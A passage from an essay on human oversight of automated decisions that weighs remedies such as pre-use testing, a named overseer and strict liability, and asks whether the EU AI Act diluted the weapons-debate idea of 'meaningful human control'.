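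Sometimes, also, only an individual can prevent a disaster. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly doubted an early-warning system reporting an American missile attack. The organisation had built the faulty system, and its procedures could not have replaced his doubt in the few minutes available. A safeguard that relies on operators judging as well as Petrov did would be reckless, because they may also doubt a system that is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Still, a rule that gave operators no duty to refuse would make them less likely to act as Petrov did.

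Organisational duties also produce documents, which can replace judgement. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto warn that EU rules on human involvement risk creating only the appearance of oversight. They think Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that overseers have almost superhuman abilities. An agency could train its caseworkers, file the certificates and pass a checklist while leaving the quota at 105 claims a day.

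These objections are good reasons to keep a duty on the operator, but they don't justify making it the main one. The 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona, which killed a pedestrian, illustrates both points. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for any driver to act on. But the car had been driving itself for nearly twenty minutes, and she could have watched the road during that time. Video showed her glancing down into her lap shortly before the impact. The car was a Volvo, and its automatic braking was off while Uber's own software was driving. Elish reports that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

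The driver was responsible for her inattention, and the company for building a system in which a brief lapse could kill someone. The Delft group's ordering of ability, authority and responsibility supports this division. An operator should be responsible only for what the organisation has given her the means to control, and the organisation should be responsible for the rest.

### Testing before use, and the cleaner's claim

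Green wants what he calls institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate for the decision at all, and present evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One model he uses is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have since 2018 needed the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

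Green would reject some uses outright because he thinks no accuracy or oversight could make them acceptable. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Applying a fixed income limit, for example, needs little discretion. If the software were reliable, Green would let it decide most such claims with little human involvement, and he warns that too much involvement could make the decisions worse. If it were unreliable, he would have people decide by default and use the software only where rigorous research shows that it helps.

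The software that refused the cleaner confuses people who share a name. A test on a few thousand past claims would probably reveal this if it included common names. The agency would then have to correct the software or do without it. If it still wanted caseworkers to review the results, it would have to test their review first with laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then with caseworkers in a laboratory. The trial would not mean much unless the caseworkers were limited to four minutes per claim. If they missed most of the planted name errors, the agency could not present them as a safeguard.

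None of the policies in Green's survey required testing people and software together before use. *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, urged the EU to add such tests to the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal.

This remedy is the most likely to prevent the refusal of the cleaner's claim. But tests measure average performance. If caseworkers caught nine name errors in ten and the council found that good enough, the cleaner's case could still be the one they missed. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, which might eventually reveal a pattern but would not by itself get the cleaner's claim reopened. A written justification can also become another document that nobody reads critically, particularly if nobody at the council understands it.

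### A named overseer who can stop the software

An agency could also appoint one official to oversee the software, with the power to reverse a refusal and to switch the software off. The AI Act already requires employers and agencies to assign oversight to competent people with authority. An agency would go beyond that requirement if it told the public who the official was and let people write to them.

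The cleaner sends a letter with her payslip. The official pays her claim, searches for other refusals involving common names, finds thirty from the same month and suspends the software. This remedy answers the worry that responsibility is spread among many people, since one person can't say that refusing was somebody else's job.

Giving a senior official the power to suspend the software works only if suspending it is a realistic option. If the agency has dismissed half its caseworkers because the software saves time, switching it off could leave thousands of people waiting for money, and the official would not dare to do it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines, and a senior official might be unwilling too. The agency would have to keep enough staff to manage without the software for a while, and promise not to punish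 an official who stops it in good faith.

She would also need to know which refusals a tribunal later overturned, since ZEW recommends giving overseers feedback on past decisions so that they can improve. Without staff, protection and feedback, she would be better paid than the operator but still take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

### Making the agency pay

Under strict liability, the agency would compensate the cleaner for a wrongful refusal whether or not anyone had been careless. She would receive the benefit and compensation for losses such as the cost of falling behind with her rent. She would not have to prove who made the mistake, however many people had contributed to it. The agency could not defend itself by pointing to the caseworker's click.

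Whether liability would also change the agency's behaviour depends on how many people claim. Suppose that checking a refusal properly costs €10 and one refusal in twenty is wrong, so the agency spends €200 on checks for each mistake it finds. If everybody wrongly refused claims and receives €1,000 in compensation, checking saves the agency money. But if only one in fifty claims, the average mistake costs the agency €20, far less than the €200 needed to find it. With these invented figures, checking saves money only if more than one in five of the people wrongly refused claim.

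That is hard to count on in welfare cases. Green makes a similar objection to laws that let people request a human review after an automated decision. Many people lack the knowledge or the means to use such a right, and the harm may already have happened by the time they succeed. The cleaner may assume that she does earn too much. A public agency also pays compensation out of public money, so the managers who set the quota may hardly notice the cost. Liability would be more effective if the agency had to tell all refused claimants which wages it had counted, so that they could spot mistakes themselves.

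The remedies can support one another. A named official could stop refusals that tests before use had failed to predict. Compensation would help people whom neither had protected, and would give the agency a reason to test carefully. If a government could adopt only one remedy, testing would probably protect the most claimants, because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

With all three in place, the caseworker would still have a duty, but a smaller one. If she had been given half an hour and the cleaner's payslip, approving the refusal would have been partly her fault. With four minutes and no payslip, she had no fair chance of finding the mistake, and an agency that disciplined her for missing it would be punishing her for a result of its own quota.

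## Whether carrying the concept into civilian law helped or diluted it

A benefits agency that gives a caseworker four minutes to approve each refusal can truthfully announce that a human oversees its software. The NGO Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" to expose this kind of nominal control. It is therefore tempting to think that lawmakers took a strong idea from the campaign against autonomous weapons and watered it down. This charge of dilution combines four claims:

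- The civilian duty of human oversight came from the weapons norm.
- The weapons norm had a definite meaning before lawmakers took it over.
- The civilian duty asks for less.
- The weaker civilian version is now affecting the rules on weapons.

These claims are largely independent. If the civilian duty requires less than the weapons norm but did not come from it, the duty is weak but not a diluted version of that norm. If the weapons norm never had a definite meaning, there was little to dilute, though a weak civilian duty might still weaken the weapons talks.

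### The paper trail from Geneva to Brussels

The best evidence that the civilian concept came from the weapons debate is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (March 2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The Group discussed meaningful human control well beyond weapons, but wrote that the principle began as a proposed constraint on future weapons, crediting Article 36 in a footnote. It wanted humans, not computers, to remain ultimately in control and therefore morally responsible. It also observed that the software in an autonomous weapon is not very different from the software in many civilian systems. Its rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, co-wrote the Delft definition of meaningful human control the same year.

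In 2019, experts appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. The international lawyer Thomas Burri explains in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that these guidelines drew explicitly on earlier work inside the EU institutions, notably the 2018 statement. The Commission followed with a white paper in 2020 and a proposed regulation in 2021. Kowalczewska (2024) notes in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* that the preamble of the final AI Act still encourages developers to apply the guidelines' seven principles where feasible.

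| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Article 36's papers, 2013 | Meaningful human control over individual attacks |
| Ethics group's statement, 2018 | Meaningful human control of weapons and driverless cars, and "meaningful human intervention" in matters that concern people |
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | "Human agency and oversight", one of seven requirements |
| Proposed AI Act, 2021 | Human oversight, which the provider builds in or leaves to the user |

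The evidence shows that the Commission's advisers knew where the phrase came from and wanted something like it in civilian life, but it does not show that the officials who drafted Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, had weapons in mind.

Burri doubted that the oversight duty came from ethics in any simple way. He described a general process of "norm diffusion", in which companies, professional bodies and NGOs settle on loose principles and domestic legislators then make them binding without a treaty. He sorted the proposal's duties for high-risk AI into four groups. Three of them, covering data, transparency, and accuracy and security, matched principles that engineers' associations and technology companies had already adopted. The fourth covered human oversight, risk management, record-keeping and self-assessment. He could not easily trace this group to ethical principles, which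 concern what is right and rarely how to organise it. He also wrote that the proposal did not require the substantive "human control" that diplomats were discussing for weapons.

His grouping oversimplifies a little, since the 2019 guidelines also called for oversight. The Asilomar principles, a list that AI researchers and others endorsed in 2017, included human control as well. The Future of Life Institute, which published that list, had funded Roff and Moyes's work on meaningful human control, so the weapons debate may have influenced the principles too. But the grouping suggests a sensible division. The idea that people should supervise AI probably reached civilian law through ethics documents, some of which drew on the weapons debate, while the form of the duty came from product regulation.

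Juliane Beck and Burri returned to the subject in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The chapter's title moves from "human control" in international law to "human oversight" in the EU Act. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that the chapter uses both concepts to examine decision-support software and focuses on the human as a fail-safe, someone in a position to prevent the machine's harmful mistakes.

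Amoroso and Tamburrini gave the human controlling a weapon three jobs: to act as a fail-safe, to ensure that someone can be held responsible, and to make grave decisions as a moral agent. Article 14 mainly requires the first. According to Burri, the Commission left responsibility gaps to a separate revision of the EU's liability laws. Article 14 does not reserve grave decisions for a moral agent.

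Article 14 also has roots outside the weapons debate. Abbink and colleagues recall that the mathematician Norbert Wiener was worried in 1960 about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica point out that the article's "human–machine interface tools" and "stop button" are technical terms foreign to legal language. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and the 1995 directive it replaced contained a similar right.

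The weapons norm may have civilian roots. The human rights lawyer Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even against people whom an army may lawfully kill. He also thought that people would not accept a computer as a judge, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human's. From such cases he drew the general principle that where lives "or other grave consequences" are at stake, an identifiable human should think about the decision and take ultimate responsibility for it. He suggested that this might be the same as meaningful human control. On this view, weapons are one application of a principle that covers all grave decisions, and EU lawmakers could have derived that principle from the example of courts.

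The weapons debate was therefore one of several sources. It probably influenced the language of control and responsibility more than it influenced the contents of Article 14.

### A clear proposal and a vague consensus

In their 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes started from the premises that most people find force without any human control unacceptable, and that pressing a fire button without understanding is not real control. These premises do not settle how much the human must understand, or whether one decision can cover strikes on three radars.

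This openness helped the phrase spread. Abbink and colleagues think many governments preferred it to an outright ban because it left room for some autonomy. People without technical training could also understand it, and diplomats could use it without first defining "autonomy". None of these advantages depended on agreement about what control requires. Burri notes that the eleven guiding principles from the first seven years of weapons talks do not mention meaningful human control as a requirement. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) still describes the concept as relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice. Roff now holds that it always meant a set of processes.

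Article 36's own rule about individual attacks was much more definite, although the NGO never fully settled where one attack ends. But the rule was a proposal, and a government could welcome the phrase without accepting it. The EU's ethics advisers did not make this distinction when they reported in 2018 that a majority of the parties to the weapons convention had endorsed the principle, which made the norm sound more settled than it was.

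The AI Act therefore dilutes the concept compared with what campaigners wanted, but governments had not agreed on a strong norm for the EU to weaken.

### Blaming the word "meaningful"

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an April essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. He finds it vague because one reader takes it to require a hand on the trigger, while another accepts an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code. He also finds it passive because, under the norms that governments are considering, an army can have control if it has a way to intervene, such as a kill switch, and a responsible chain of command, even if its soldiers never use either.

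He would prefer "mindful" human control. The user would have to be present, conscious and undistracted, and would have to notice when they were too tired, stressed or poorly informed to decide well. An interface could help by making the user check other sources for civilians near a target before approving an attack. After a harmful incident, investigators could ask whether the user had paid attention, and whether they had trusted or dismissed the machine without thinking.

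The complaint about passivity is the stronger part of his argument, and it applies equally to civilian law. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a system, and an employer could comply by providing a stop button that nobody presses for years. But the Geneva drafts on weapons, which governments negotiated separately, have the same weakness, so the transfer to civilian law is unlikely to have caused it.

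The complaint about vagueness is less convincing. The Geneva drafts used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful" for some time, and governments still disagreed because they wanted different things. A government that rejects a human check on every strike would still reject it if it were called mindfulness. The new word would be particularly hard to apply to a ship's air defences, which may have seconds to react, because Holland Michel thinks a mindful act cannot be rushed. He concedes that it may be too late to change the term and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful. That seems more promising than a new name because it gives an investigator specific things to look for.

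### What a rejected applicant can demand

Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant and nobody at the company looks at her application. The consequences depend on the rule.

| Rule | What follows if no human looked |
|---|---|
| Article 36's rule, if lawmakers had applied it to hiring | The rejection is unlawful |
| GDPR, Article 22 | She can invoke a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, unless an exception applies |
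| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An authority can ask whether the provider and the employer had made effective oversight possible |

The AI Act's oversight rule requires the least in her case. The GDPR comes closest to what campaigners wanted for attacks, because it concerns one decision about one person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent, which Burri calls loopholes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

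The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR, so she keeps these rights. Kowalczewska notes that the Act also entitles her to an explanation of the software's role in the decision. Civilian law therefore offers her more than the oversight rule alone, although she has to know about her rights and use them.

Burri's main criticism of the proposed Act was that it dealt with substantive problems through procedure. It did not specify which risks are acceptable, and instead relied on the assumption that a provider who diligently followed a series of steps would reach an acceptable result. He called such duties "soft". They leave providers free to use their own judgement, but a court might disagree with that judgement after someone has been harmed. Burri also asked whether individuals or competitors could sue a provider for neglecting these procedures, and left the question open.

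Whether this counts as dilution depends on the starting point. The duty is strong compared with earlier European law, and Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, describes the proposal as that law's first general and sharply worded requirement of human oversight over AI. But it is weak compared with Heyns's principle, at least if being refused a job counts as a grave consequence, because nobody has to think about the applicant before the software rejects her.

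Heyns, however, distinguished a driverless car, which may cause harm that its designers tried to avoid, from a weapon, whose purpose is to inflict harm. Lawmakers could cite this distinction to justify asking for less control in civilian life. That argument is stronger for cars than for hiring software, because software that rejects an applicant is doing what its designers intended. In that respect it resembles a weapon, though the harm is far less serious.

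### Whether civilian law has changed the weapons rules

Kowalczewska finds that risk-based thinking is increasingly entering debates about military AI. Her evidence comes from two proposals that governments made in the Geneva talks.

In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a "two-tier approach". The first tier would rule out autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The second would require states to maintain appropriate human control over all other autonomous weapons through measures at every stage from development to use. In May 2023, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States proposed draft articles that would forbid autonomous weapons whose design conflicts with international humanitarian law, such as those designed to target civilians, and require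 measures to reduce the risks of other autonomous weapons.

Kowalczewska compares both proposals to the AI Act's division between banned uses and high-risk systems. But the 2022 proposal fits poorly with the claim of dilution, because it combined risk management with a ban on weapons "entirely" outside human control. Even a little human control would be enough to avoid that ban. Still, the seven governments evidently saw no contradiction between assessing levels of risk and keeping a minimum requirement for human control.

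The details are also similar:

| Subject | Weapons drafts | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Interfaces and controls that people can easily understand (2023 draft articles) | Interface tools that enable people to oversee the system |
| Training | Guidance and training on appropriate use (2023 draft articles) | Overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Automation bias | Measures against it (2023 draft articles and the 2025 rolling text) | Overseers who can remain aware of it |

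The weapons drafters could have borrowed from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, but they may have reached the same solutions independently, as people who face the same problem often do. Anyone who knows how operators come to trust machines too much will recommend clear displays and good training, whether the machine fires missiles or ranks job applicants. Armies had learned about this problem from air-defence accidents long before the AI Act. Poland is also the only EU member among the seven states behind the 2023 draft articles, so the Act was not an obvious model for the group.

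Kowalczewska herself attributes the likeness to shared ethical foundations. She also makes the texts look more alike by translating a common definition of autonomous weapons into the AI Act's vocabulary. She is partly an advocate, since she wants governments to adopt a risk-based approach like the Act's for weapons. Better evidence of borrowing would be a weapons draft that repeated the Act's distinctive wording, or a delegate who cited the Act as a model.

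Military practice explains the pressure for weaker weapons rules better than civilian law does. Ingvild Bode argues, in her work on air defence with Tom Watts, that practice can change what people regard as adequate control without any negotiation. An army gives a machine one more task because incoming missiles are too fast for a person. Operators get used to supervising, other armies introduce similar systems, and few people object. Eventually, most officers take "control" to mean this reduced human role. A diplomat who then proposes a stricter rule seems to be attacking weapons that are already widely accepted.

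Arguments in the Geneva talks fit this account. Paul Scharre in 2014, citing existing weapons, and Singapore in 2026, citing air defence, both used current practice to limit what a rule may demand, and neither relied on civilian law. These arguments don't prove that practice caused the weaker wording, because other governments objected for legal reasons, such as doubt about whether IHL requires human control at all.

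Civilian practice could still have a similar effect in future. If office workers come to regard a few seconds' review as normal, soldiers who use similar software may too. The AI Act sets no precedent for this, because its preamble leaves lethal force to public international law. Kowalczewska attributes the Act's military exclusion mainly to the division of powers between the EU and its member states, not to a difference in ethics. But engineers and suppliers can carry habits from one field to the other even where the law does not apply. So far there is little evidence that this has weakened any weapons rule.

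### What civilian law gained

Supporters of the transfer can point to the EU, which has enacted binding duties with concrete measures that a software company can act on, although lawmakers have postponed the date they take effect. The weapons talks, by contrast, have produced a non-binding report thirteen years after Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

Burri predicted that national legislators would fix their own rules on AI before governments attempted a treaty, so the treaty could only restate them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since produced a Framework Convention on AI that does less than that for oversight. Amoroso, in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, found that human oversight featured prominently throughout the drafting but that the final text does not expressly require it.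 The convention's explanatory report still refers to oversight, but Amoroso does not regard it as an authoritative source of legal obligations. The binding duty that supporters praise therefore comes from EU law, and other countries cannot rely on this convention to supply it.

Civilian law also protects people who would be left out if human control were required only for lethal force. The EU's ethics advisers said in 2018 that it is wrong to manage and decide about humans in the way one manages objects or data, even if the technology allows it. A rejected applicant is in no physical danger, but she can reasonably resent being treated that way.

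How much credit or blame the weapons debate deserves for this is uncertain. The EU might well have written something like Article 14 without any talk of meaningful human control, because data protection law already limited automated decisions and engineers already knew about interfaces and stop buttons.

### Weak arrangements under a strong name

The harm, if there is any, comes more from the shared phrase than from the law. "Meaningful human control" can now refer to a ban on attacks that no person has judged, to a machine that meets the Delft conditions of tracking and tracing, or to a company's arrangements for supervising its software. An organisation that meets only the weakest of these demands can therefore get credit for meeting the strongest. The AI Act uses a different term, "human oversight", so the confusion comes mainly from people who treat the terms as equivalent. Abbink and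 colleagues deliberately did not try to settle on one notion for their handbook. That makes sense in a book about cars, clinics and weapons, but readers have to work out which demand each author is making.

Suppose a company sells image-recognition software to an airport and to an army. The AI Act classes the airport's use as high-risk, so the company documents that trained staff can understand the software's output and override it. It then shows the same file to the defence ministry as proof of meaningful human control. The file may be accurate and useful to the army's engineers, but it contains no evidence that anyone will judge individual attacks, and a minister who wants to buy the software has little reason to ask for any.

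The civilian version can also mislead people in civilian life. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the AI Act's version of it could remain an illusion of control. The paper objects that the Act relies on doubtful assumptions about how well people judge, what they can know about a system, and what their institutions are responsible for.

An illusion of this kind can hurt the overseer. Abbink and colleagues explain that the law normally has to establish by some independent test that people are in control before it holds them accountable. It may not declare them in control just so that somebody can take the blame. If an agency's paperwork counted as control, the caseworker with four minutes per claim would be accountable for software she could not control. The EU's ethics advisers saw this danger when they brought the concept into the civilian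 debate, and in their 2018 statement they asked whether humans would end up as "moral crumple zones", there only to absorb liability.
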